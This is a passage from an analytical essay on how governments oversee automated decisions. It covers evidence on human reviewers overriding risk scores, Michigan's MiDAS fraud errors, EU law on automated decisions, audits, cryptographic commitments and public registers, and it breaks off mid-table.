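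A score can also change how much people care about risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions about bail and about government loans for home improvements. The researchers separated each person's estimate of the risk from the decision she made. Seeing a score made the estimates more accurate but made participants less willing to lend at any given level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. If the benefits office put a fraud score beside each hardship claim, its officials might become stingier in the same way, even though no councillor had voted for a stricter policy.

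### Judges and caseworkers who override scores

Professionals might do better than the public because they have experience and often more information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied about 60 bail judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A program recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. Their only legal aim was to release most people while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests, so the researchers could measure success.

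A detained defendant has no chance to miss court, so nobody can see whether detaining him was necessary. Angelova and colleagues used the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges to address this problem. Some judges released many more people than others, and those extra releases helped the researchers see how similar defendants behave when free. They then compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look unskilled.

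On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program would have done, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing at random. The other 10% beat the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did but used different information. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

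This is the best evidence against letting every reviewer override predictions freely, and it also shows that choosing the right reviewers could make a large difference. Its main limitation is that these judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that tended to last less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about reviewers who listen to the person affected. Also, no later event would show who was right about a hardship claim.

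Overrides can also defeat the purpose of a system. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consult a risk assessment tool. Green and Chen (2019) report that the tool recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released that way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky's judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. However, Green and Chen cite another analysis that found no effect on disparities.

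Algorithmic recommendations influence judges in close cases. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this happens because judges can point to the recommendation if a defendant offends, which makes a mistake less damaging to them. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude from the research as a whole that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

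Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which hotline calls to investigate with the help of a score that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. The staff could see the caller's allegations, which the score did not use, and this probably helped them notice when a score made no sense. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses this result and also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova with the opposite result, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

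### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. MiDAS sent them questionnaires, often to online mailboxes they no longer checked. If they didn't reply, it could find them guilty of fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. It decided some cases alone and passed others to an investigator. The agency stopped the fully automated decisions in August 2015.

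The state later re-examined its accusations. In the first batch of automated cases, it found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from this batch. By the end, the state had reviewed 62,784 cases and reversed about 44,000, and it was refunding $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

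An investigator had handled 22,589 of those cases, and the State of Michigan reversed 44% of them. That leaves about 34,000 reversals among the roughly 40,200 other cases, or 85%. Comparing 85% with 44% is fairer than comparing 93% with 44% because it covers the whole review.

| | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | about 40,200 | about 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

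Accusations were more reliable when staff took part, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received stronger cases. The figures also leave out accusations that investigators dropped, so nobody can calculate from them how many errors investigators caught or how many real frauds they let go. A reversal meant that the person had not committed fraud, though the state said that in most of these cases the person had still received money they were not entitled to.

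Even so, an error rate of 44% after a person has looked at the case is terrible. *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, contains part of the explanation. In 72% of the reversed cases that involved staff, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual wages. An investigator who accepts averaging as a proper method will confirm the errors it causes, however carefully she reads the file.

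Michigan also shows how little appeals can achieve on their own. According to WKAR, the review covered people who had not appealed, so about 44,000 unjustified findings had stood because nobody challenged them. When people did appeal, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41% of cases in the year to September 2016. The people wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

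### Recent tests of reviewers

An agency can test its reviewers by hiding known errors among correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Overriding the system at every disagreement would have reduced the total number of errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. It would have raised a 5% error rate to 12.3%.

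The experts also gave their own ratings, which they could revise after seeing the system's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often noticed an error without acting on it. Teaching quality leaves more room for honest disagreement than an income limit does, so a benefits office might get better figures. It could find out with little effort by planting a few dozen errors a month, which would also give its reviewers a reason to stay alert.

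Reviewers do better when software helps them check evidence. An American court can enter a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a debt lawsuit, but somebody should first check that the creditor's papers are in order. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers made this check with and without an AI tool that pointed them to the relevant passages. The tool raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%. They also made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and took 24% to 34% less time.

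That result compares people who had the tool with people who did not. It does not test whether a person improves on the machine, which people usually fail to do. In a 2021 review, Hemmer and colleagues found 53 articles that measured people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. People with the algorithm's help did best in only 16 of them, which is a minority but enough to show that review can work.

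Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if there were enough people to review every decision properly, they could make the decisions themselves and nobody would need the automation. This is right when checking an answer takes as long as working it out, but checking can be much quicker if the software shows where each figure came from.

A reviewer cannot find every error by checking what the software produced. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal documents, separates errors of commission, such as an invented court case, from errors of omission, such as a relevant case that the software missed. A reviewer can look up the cases a document cites, but has to repeat the research to find one it leaves out. If a language model summarises a long application for a heating allowance and omits the applicant's dialysis machine, an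 official who reads only the summary will approve a refusal that looks sound.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Many governments nevertheless rely on human review as their main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

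Green, who also ran the experiments with Chen, thinks all of these approaches fail. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding someone to approve them, which Wagner calls quasi-automation. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Under policies that call for meaningful review, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the software, understand it and avoid depending on it. But most judges can already disagree with risk scores, and none of the policies defines what level of review is enough. Green concludes that such policies give agencies false confidence in bad software, and proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it.

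The evidence since then supports Green's doubts about average reviewers. It gives less support for rejecting human review in general, because the best judges beat the program and the child welfare workers caught many of its errors. The survey covers only what policies say, so it cannot show how often they led agencies to adopt worse software.

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. European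 regulators have said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision about the loan. If the city bought a hardship score from a supplier and nearly always followed it, Article 22 could therefore apply to the supplier even though an official signed every letter. The court did not specify how closely a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it.

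The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer needs. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used for public benefits and credit. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements are sensible, but a reviewer can know about that tendency and still have it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit.

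### The Uber fine

Regulators have begun to impose large penalties under Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €824,990,000 fine against Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

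The authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human decision. If the ratings stayed low, the software closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out, and the authority found that Uber had not told them enough about the automation. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Biçer (2026), Uber said it fundamentally disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. The company also said that people now take part in decisions about drivers' accounts and that drivers can challenge them.

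Since the authority found that nobody had reviewed these decisions, the case does not settle how much review would have been enough. That question now applies to Uber's new arrangements. One possible test of whether oversight is merely nominal, used in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), is how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. This rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrides the software may be approving everything without checking, or the software may be right. The bail judges overrode their program in 18% of cases, so their oversight was more than nominal, but most of them made things worse. A regulator would learn more from whether reviewers catch planted errors, how long they spend on each case and what happens when drivers appeal.

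### Assessors without an override

Australia has taken the power to override away from the assessors who meet older people applying for care. In November 2025 the government made its Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory. Assessors collect information about each applicant, and the tool uses it to calculate how much funding the person can receive. iTnews reported in 2026 that many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were given a lower level of support. Their assessors could see the problem but could not change the result.

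A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The number of requests does not measure how often the tool was wrong, because many people never complain and some complaints are mistaken. A ban on overrides can be defended because it stops assessors from favouring people they like and from spoiling correct decisions, but it also stops them from correcting wrong ones. When someone's health has plainly declined but her funding has fallen, the assessor has the kind of outside information that the reviewers in Allegheny County had and Green and Chen's participants lacked.

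Senators from several parties passed a bill to require the tool to "support, not replace" the judgment of assessors, who could then overrule it about an older person's care. The lower house had not yet passed the bill when iTnews reported on it. By contrast, another bill, on disability insurance, would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion.

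## Checks that do not depend on a reviewer

The assessors in Australia could see that a calculation was wrong but had no power to change it. Even a reviewer who has that power sees one case at a time, and she usually works for the office whose software she checks. Constitutions address a similar problem by dividing power among several bodies, and a city could do the same with its heating allowance. The council would write the rule and the benefits office would run the software. An auditor who reports to the council would test the software, and a household could challenge a refusal before a tribunal that the benefits office does not control.

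Dividing the work achieves little if these bodies cannot find out what the others are doing. During Robodebt, for example, officials misled the Ombudsman's office. The city therefore needs evidence that the benefits office cannot easily withhold or alter, and someone outside that office who can act on it.

### Proving which rule the office used

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing a program's source code, the most obvious check, is often neither necessary nor enough. Most people cannot read code, and experts often struggle to predict what a program will do. If software learned its rule from data, the code shows the learning method but little about the rule. Publication can also help tax cheats avoid an audit. A household that has read the code still cannot tell whether the office used that code in its case.

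Kroll and colleagues propose using cryptography instead. Suppose the city uses a program to score applications for possible fraud and wants to keep the criteria secret. Before winter, the benefits office feeds the program and a random secret key into a function, which produces a short string of characters called a cryptographic commitment. The office prints the string in a newspaper. Nobody can work out the program from the string or feasibly find a different program and key that match it. If a judge later orders the office to hand over the program and the key, an expert can repeat the calculation. A match proves that the office had this exact program on the day it published the string. Kroll and colleagues compare the commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, except that anyone can keep a copy of the envelope and nobody has to guard it.

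A commitment alone does not show that the office ever used the program. The office could also have sealed a meaningless file, and a judge who opened it years later would know only that something was wrong. The office can address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard teaching example, two millionaires agree that the richer one will pay for lunch, and they find out who is richer without either learning how much the other has.

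For each household, the benefits office would make cryptographic commitments to the program, the household's data and the decision. It would then publish a proof that this program, run on this data, gives this decision. The household could check the proof with ordinary software. It could also check that everybody else received the same commitment to the program, which would show that the office had not written a special rule for that household. The criteria and the other households' data would stay secret.

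Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the US State Department's visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Some applicants suspect that the department picks favourites, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think they won by helping American agencies. Programming errors produced wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Outsiders could not check the draw, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system and would have picked different winners on a second run. The department could not publish the list of entrants, because many want to keep their applications private.

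In the redesigned lottery, the department would commit to its software long before the draw. A small number called a seed would determine every random choice. Outside organisations would help to generate the seed, so the department could not keep trying seeds until its favourites won. The department would then publish commitments to the entries and a proof that the software, the entries and the seed produced the announced result. A dishonest official could still add invented entries and give any winning places to friends, which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge is harder to rule out.

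These proofs establish consistency, which is much weaker than fairness. Robodebt applied one averaging formula to everybody. The department could have issued a valid proof with every notice, and the debts would have been just as false. The proofs also take the data as given, so they would not reveal that a clerk had wrongly counted a lodger's rent as income.

Kroll and colleagues say that consistent rules can be bad policy. They add that a proof can cover some other properties, such as that a credit score would be the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. The American healthcare algorithm supports Kim's point. Because it predicted costs, it underestimated the needs of Black patients, even though changing a patient's recorded race might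 not have changed the score.

Households can check the city's income limit without cryptography. Neither the rule nor their own income needs to be kept secret from them, so the office can print both in the letter and let them check the decision. Cryptography is worth using for cases such as fraud scores and lotteries, where there is a good reason to keep the rule or the data private.

### Keeping records that nobody can quietly change

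A log records what the software did in each case. Calo and Citron found that people who lost benefits had trouble challenging the decisions because the systems kept no audit trail from which anyone could reconstruct the reason. At a November 2024 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, 78 researchers, officials and people from industry discussed what such a trail should contain. They concluded that the record has to show whether anyone has tampered with it, and that the advice to "just log everything" fails because investigators need relevant evidence they can understand (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*).

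Logs are better at showing that something happened than that something never happened. The benefits office can easily record that it sent every refused household a letter with the income figure. Showing that the program never puts one group at a disadvantage is much harder, because the designers would have to decide in advance which records bear on that question, and in some applications software cannot answer it.

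A tamper-evident log could have helped subpostmasters challenge Horizon's records. If the system had sent each subpostmaster a commitment to her branch's records every evening, she could have kept it on her computer. Had Fujitsu's staff later changed the records remotely, she could have proved in court that they no longer matched the commitment. This would not have prevented the false shortfall in Dalmellington, where Horizon recorded one transfer four times, because the log would have preserved the error. But it would also have shown four identical transfers in quick succession, which the subpostmaster's lawyer could have questioned.

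### Random audits

Somebody still has to check whether the decisions were right. An auditor can do this by picking past decisions at random and deciding each case again without seeing the program's answer. She can spend two hours on a file and phone the household, which an official who approves 100 cases a day cannot do.

If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases include at least one wrong decision is

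1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen cases has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For a small error rate *p*, an auditor needs roughly 3/*p* cases to have the same chance.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | 100 cases | 300 cases | 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
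| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The sample size an audit needs hardly depends on how many decisions the office makes, so an audit costs a large agency little more than it costs a small one. This makes the failure at Michigan's unemployment agency hard to excuse. The state eventually reversed 93% of the agency's first batch of fully automated fraud findings, so a random sample of ten would have contained about nine wrong ones.

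An audit can find no errors even when the system makes many. If a sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but a 1% error rate across 10,000 decisions would still affect 100 households. A sample of 300 also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, since three errors would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%.

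Errors that fall on a small group are easy to miss. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 applicants have medical equipment at home, and the program decides all 50 cases wrongly. A random sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of including at least one of these cases, but it will usually include only one or two, which look like isolated mistakes. If the auditor also draws 20 cases from that group alone, she will find 20 errors. But she first has to suspect that the program is failing this group, and caseworkers and applicants are most likely to alert her.

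The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she catches only 40% of them, like the imaginary official who reviewed the city's decisions, and the error rate is 1%, checking 300 cases gives her a 70% chance of finding at least one error. She needs to check about 750 for a 95% chance. A larger sample does not help an auditor who accepts a false method, as Michigan's investigators did, so the council should have a lawyer check the auditor's criteria against the rule before the audit starts.

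Whoever tests the system should also be able to read its code. Kroll and colleagues call testing a system only by its inputs and outputs the weakest available method, because it often shows that something is wrong without showing why. A city that buys its software has to require access to the code in the contract.

### Leaving some cases to people

An audit finds the program's mistakes but does not show whether officials would have made fewer. To find out, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose prospective benchmarking in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*. When an agency introduces a tool, staff still decide a random share of cases the old way, and the agency compares the results.

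The random choice is essential. To evaluate a tool that groups similar disability cases, the US Social Security Administration compared branches that had volunteered to use it with branches that had refused. The volunteer branches made fewer errors and worked faster, but Engstrom and Ho point out that this may be because they had more committed managers.

Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications and gives 500 of them, chosen at random, to officials. The officials refuse 14% of their cases, and the program refuses 20% of the other 9,500. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points, so the program is almost certainly stricter. The comparison does not show which of them is right, since the officials may be too generous. The city could also run the program on the same 500 cases without telling the officials its answers, and the auditor could then examine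 each case where they disagreed.

Benchmarking can also show when a learned rule has stopped working, as may happen if fuel prices or applicants' circumstances change, because the program's decisions will differ more from the officials' decisions. It lets a city hold a supplier to a standard of performance even if the city cannot inspect the supplier's software. It also helps officials keep their skills, since they go on deciding real cases.

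Engstrom and Ho warn that staff who have worked with the tool may look only for the problems it flags, so the benchmark decisions gradually come to resemble the tool's. They recommend including people who learned the job before the tool arrived. They also warn that staff who fear for their jobs may work unusually hard on the benchmark cases to make the tool look bad, and that those who like it may do the opposite. They argue that unusually careful decisions are still useful, because they reveal errors the tool could learn to avoid, and that reviewing in teams makes cheating harder.

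Another objection is that households in the same circumstances may get different answers depending on the draw. The city can reduce this problem in the 500 benchmark cases, where it would have both answers, by paying any household that either the officials or the program approved. This would cost slightly more, and the city would still learn just as much.

Agencies are unlikely to benchmark their software voluntarily, because they gain more from announcing successes than from looking for failures. Engstrom and Ho give the example of Sunnyvale, a Californian city that became famous in the 1990s for measuring every department's performance. When its overall index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it dropped the index. Engstrom and Ho suggest that Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or that courts could treat decisions made with unbenchmarked software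 as arbitrary. For the heating allowance, the auditor should choose the cases and define an error before anyone sees the results.

### Public registers

People cannot question a system if they do not know it exists, so several governments publish registers of the systems they use. Canada's federal government released its first register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries.

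The register covers 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. About 86% of the systems are for the government's own staff, and many entries emphasise faster work and smaller backlogs. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Few explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes, and many entries for systems that sort or summarise documents do not mention that the output can be wrong.

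For example, Canada's border agency uses a tool called Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. But its entry includes almost nothing about what officers do with a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag leads to an automatic search or is only a hint. Das and colleagues also could not find an entry for Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process visa applications, which critics have questioned for years. The department may have listed it under another name or left it out.

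They conclude that the register makes systems visible without helping anyone to contest them. That is a fair description of the entries, but less so of the agencies, which may train their staff well without mentioning it. Even in this form the register has some value, because a journalist or a lawyer now knows which agency to ask about which system. It would be more useful if each entry named the official who answers for the system, gave the results of the latest audit and explained how to appeal. It should also cover coded rules, because a register limited to AI could easily have omitted the Robodebt software, which used only division and subtraction.

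### Approval before use

All of these checks apply to a system that somebody has already decided to use. Green wants agencies to justify that decision first, in a two-stage process that begins with a written report on why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the software is reliable enough for what is at stake and that the decision does not depend too heavily on discretion. If the agency plans to have people oversee the software, it would also have to show by experiment that they can. Green suggests testing members of the public first, because that is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would do the work.

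In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and cannot use the software until the public or an elected body approves it. Green models this on a 2018 Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance on surveillance technology. A city department that wants such technology must report on its uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes. National agencies could instead publish a proposal and respond to comments, as American agencies do with other rules. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* makes a similar case for systems that staff must use and that determine how staff may reason about a claim.

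This would put responsibility on the people who chose the software and make it harder for them to blame an official who missed an error. It would also have made a difference to WISeR, which began without a vote in Congress. But a council can approve a report it has barely read, and the agency that wants the software also writes the report. The process also favors existing procedures, since a slow and inconsistent manual system can survive because nobody asks the benefits office to justify it. The council could reduce this imbalance by requiring the report to include current officials' error rates. It could also limit its approval to two years, so that it would have audit results when it next voted.

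### Notice and reasons

A refused household knows things that no auditor does, such as whether the income figure is right, but it can use that knowledge only if it knows what the office decided and why. Katherine Strandburg observes that institutions demand reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable. This explains why a judge has to write an opinion. The opinion has to show that the result fits the rules, so that others can check, but it need not describe the judge's actual thinking.

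Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, adds that the people affected by decisions are not the only ones who need explanations. In a large system, some people set the goals, others turn the goals into criteria, and others apply the criteria or review the results. They all depend on explanations from one another. If the council learns that most refusals involve households just over the limit, it may reconsider the limit. If a caseworker can see how the program reached a strange result, she can tell the designers which question is faulty. A program that gives only a score disrupts these exchanges. Strandburg thinks that judging how the criteria will work in unusual cases becomes especially difficult, as does communication between data scientists and subject experts. But an agency can still explain a great deal about an inscrutable model, including its target,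 its data and the tests it passed.

Explanations to individuals usually include a few facts. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) examines two kinds. American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, such as a short credit history. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result. The benefits office might write, "You would have qualified if your monthly income had been £20 lower."

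The household whose only income is a weekly wage of £350 can do little with a letter that gives "income too high" as the reason. The counterfactual is better because it shows the household how close it came. But neither reveals that the program divided annual income by twelve, or that the household would have qualified under another reasonable definition of a month. A household that receives only the counterfactual may cut its working hours when it should have appealed. If a learned rule weighs forty facts, the office has to choose which to mention, and it may choose the ones that are hardest to dispute.

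European law has moved towards explanations that people can use. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is a sensible compromise, because the company no longer judges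 its own claim to secrecy.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions in which an official had the final say, so an agency cannot avoid it by having someone click "confirm". But the Act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A household refused under a coded income limit would have to rely on other laws for an explanation, even though coded rules are the easiest to explain.

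### Three American lawsuits

Rights to notice and reasons have forced American agencies to reveal how their systems worked, as lawsuits in Idaho, Houston and Arkansas show.

Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A federal court ordered disclosure, and the case grew into a class action for about 4,000 people. Their lawyers found that the state had built the formula from a small and faulty set of records. In 2016 the court held that the state had violated due process, because the formula was unreliable and the notices gave people too little information to challenge their budgets.

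Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate, from pupils' test scores, how much each teacher had contributed to their progress. The district relied on these estimates when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change everybody else's score. In 2017 a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

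The same court rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too irrational for the district to use. American constitutional law sets a low standard of rationality, which a government can meet even with a fairly bad method. The teachers partly succeeded because they could not check the scores. If SAS had published its formula, they might have won nothing, even if the formula was poor.

In 2018 an Arkansas state judge barred the home-care algorithm because the agency had not properly told the public about the change before adopting it. Danielle Citron had argued ten years earlier that software which makes policy should go through the procedure for making rules, and in this case a court enforced that procedure. The judge did not decide how many hours of care a disabled person should get, and the state could try again after giving proper notice.

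Each of these cases required lawyers and usually took several years, and the people affected had already lost care or faced dismissal. Lawsuits are therefore a poor way to correct individual errors, though they work well for obtaining documents that an agency does not want to release.

### When procedure protects a bad system

Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that most of these checks will fail, drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's study of how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up training courses, written policies and diversity offices with little power. Judges came to accept these as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, even where women and minorities were no better off. Waldman expects companies to treat explanations and human review the same way, using them to produce documents they can show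 to anyone who complains.

Procedure can also stop people from asking whether a system should exist. Since 1963, American states have had to provide lawyers for poor defendants in serious criminal cases. Waldman cites, for example, the legal scholar Paul Butler, who argues that this right makes the criminal justice system look fair and so discourages people from asking why it imprisons so many of the poor.

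Robodebt and WISeR fit this account. Australians could correct the figures in a Robodebt notice, but this did not address the use of averaging. CMS can point to the clinicians who approve WISeR's refusals, but their approval does not address the payment terms.

Waldman proposes substantive tests, in which independent experts would examine a system before and after its introduction. A system that failed would not go into use. The tests would follow the example of a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. A government could limit such differences in error rates between groups and ban any program that exceeded the limit.

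The reply is that a substantive test needs procedures too, because somebody has to appoint the experts, give them access, set the passing mark and stop the system if it fails. A company that can turn a training course into a mere symbol of compliance can do the same with an auditor's certificate, particularly if it hires and pays the auditor, as Waldman proposes. The test is also easiest to apply where each case has a known answer. Buolamwini and Gebru knew the gender of the people in their photographs, but nobody has a list of correct answers for "undue hardship". For such decisions, a fair hearing may be the best available evidence that the result is acceptable. Procedure also helped expose the faults in Idaho, which came to light through a lawsuit about it.

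Waldman's criticism is still a good reason to judge any check by what happens when it finds a fault. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model after a trial went badly. If an auditor finds that a city wrongly refuses 3% of households and the welfare office only has to "consider" her report, the audit mainly helps the office look responsible. A council could instead set a limit in advance, so that the software stops and officials take over whenever the estimated error rate exceeds it.

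### No court for code

None of these bodies has the job of deciding whether a program implements the law correctly. Albiston and colleagues record a remark at their workshop that there is no "code court" to do this. Courts have spent centuries settling what statutes mean, and their rulings bind later cases, whereas a programmer's interpretation takes effect at once and can go unexamined for years. A machine-checked proof does not replace such a court, because somebody still has to rule on whether the specification matches the statute.

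Ordinary courts can do some of this checking, but only after somebody sues. A judge who hears a household's appeal can rule that the office misread "a month", and a court in Idaho examined a whole formula.

The city could give its tribunal two further powers. First, the tribunal could rule on invented cases. Before winter, anyone, including the auditor or a welfare charity, could submit one and ask whether the household qualifies. The benefits office would have to run the case through its program, and correct the program if its answer differed from the tribunal's. Second, when the tribunal found an error in a real case, it could order the office to pay every other household affected by the same error.

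Some of these questions would have no legal answer, such as what "a month" means if the council never defined it. A tribunal that picked a definition would be writing the rule itself. The tribunal should instead send such questions back to the council, and the office should pay the households affected until the council replies.

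## Deciding case by case whether to automate

Audits, appeals and public registers all cost money, and some decisions need so many checks that automating them saves nothing. Before it buys any software, the city therefore has to work out which of its decisions suit a machine. It can start by comparing the proposed system with the procedure it would replace. Does the system change

1. who sets the rule,
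2. who may depart from it,
3. who must give reasons,
4. who can detect an error, and
5. how fast somebody can undo one?

This list, which no single author proposes, combines Citron's work on programmers who make policy, the studies of officials who override scores, the American cases on notice and reasons, and failures such as Robodebt, where lawyers spotted the error years before anyone corrected it. The city has to ask each question about the old procedure too, because if officials never gave reasons, automation does not take them away. The city cannot simply add up the answers, since a loss on one question may outweigh gains on the other four.

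### Three procedures before and after

The table applies the questions to three imaginary cases. In the first, software takes over from clerks who issue a fixed penalty for late tax returns. In the second, a questionnaire and a formula replace a nurse who decides how much home care a disabled person needs. In the third, a model replaces the judge who decides whether to remove a child from her parents.

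| | Late-filing penalty | Care-needs assessment | Removal of a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | The legislature, before and after | Before, the agency and each nurse; after, whoever chose the questions and weights | Before, the legislature and the courts; after, also whoever built and instructed the model |
| Who may depart from it | Before, any clerk, unofficially; after, an appeals officer | Before, the nurse; after, nobody, unless the design includes an override | Before, the judge, within the law; after, nobody until an appeal |
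| Who must give reasons | Before, nobody in practice; after, the tax office, in every letter | Before, the nurse; after, the agency, which may know only the total | Before, the judge; after, nobody who weighed the evidence |
| Who can detect an error | Before, the taxpayer; after, also anyone who searches the records | Before, the nurse and the family; after, the family and an auditor | Before, the parents' lawyer and a higher court; after, the same people, with less to question |
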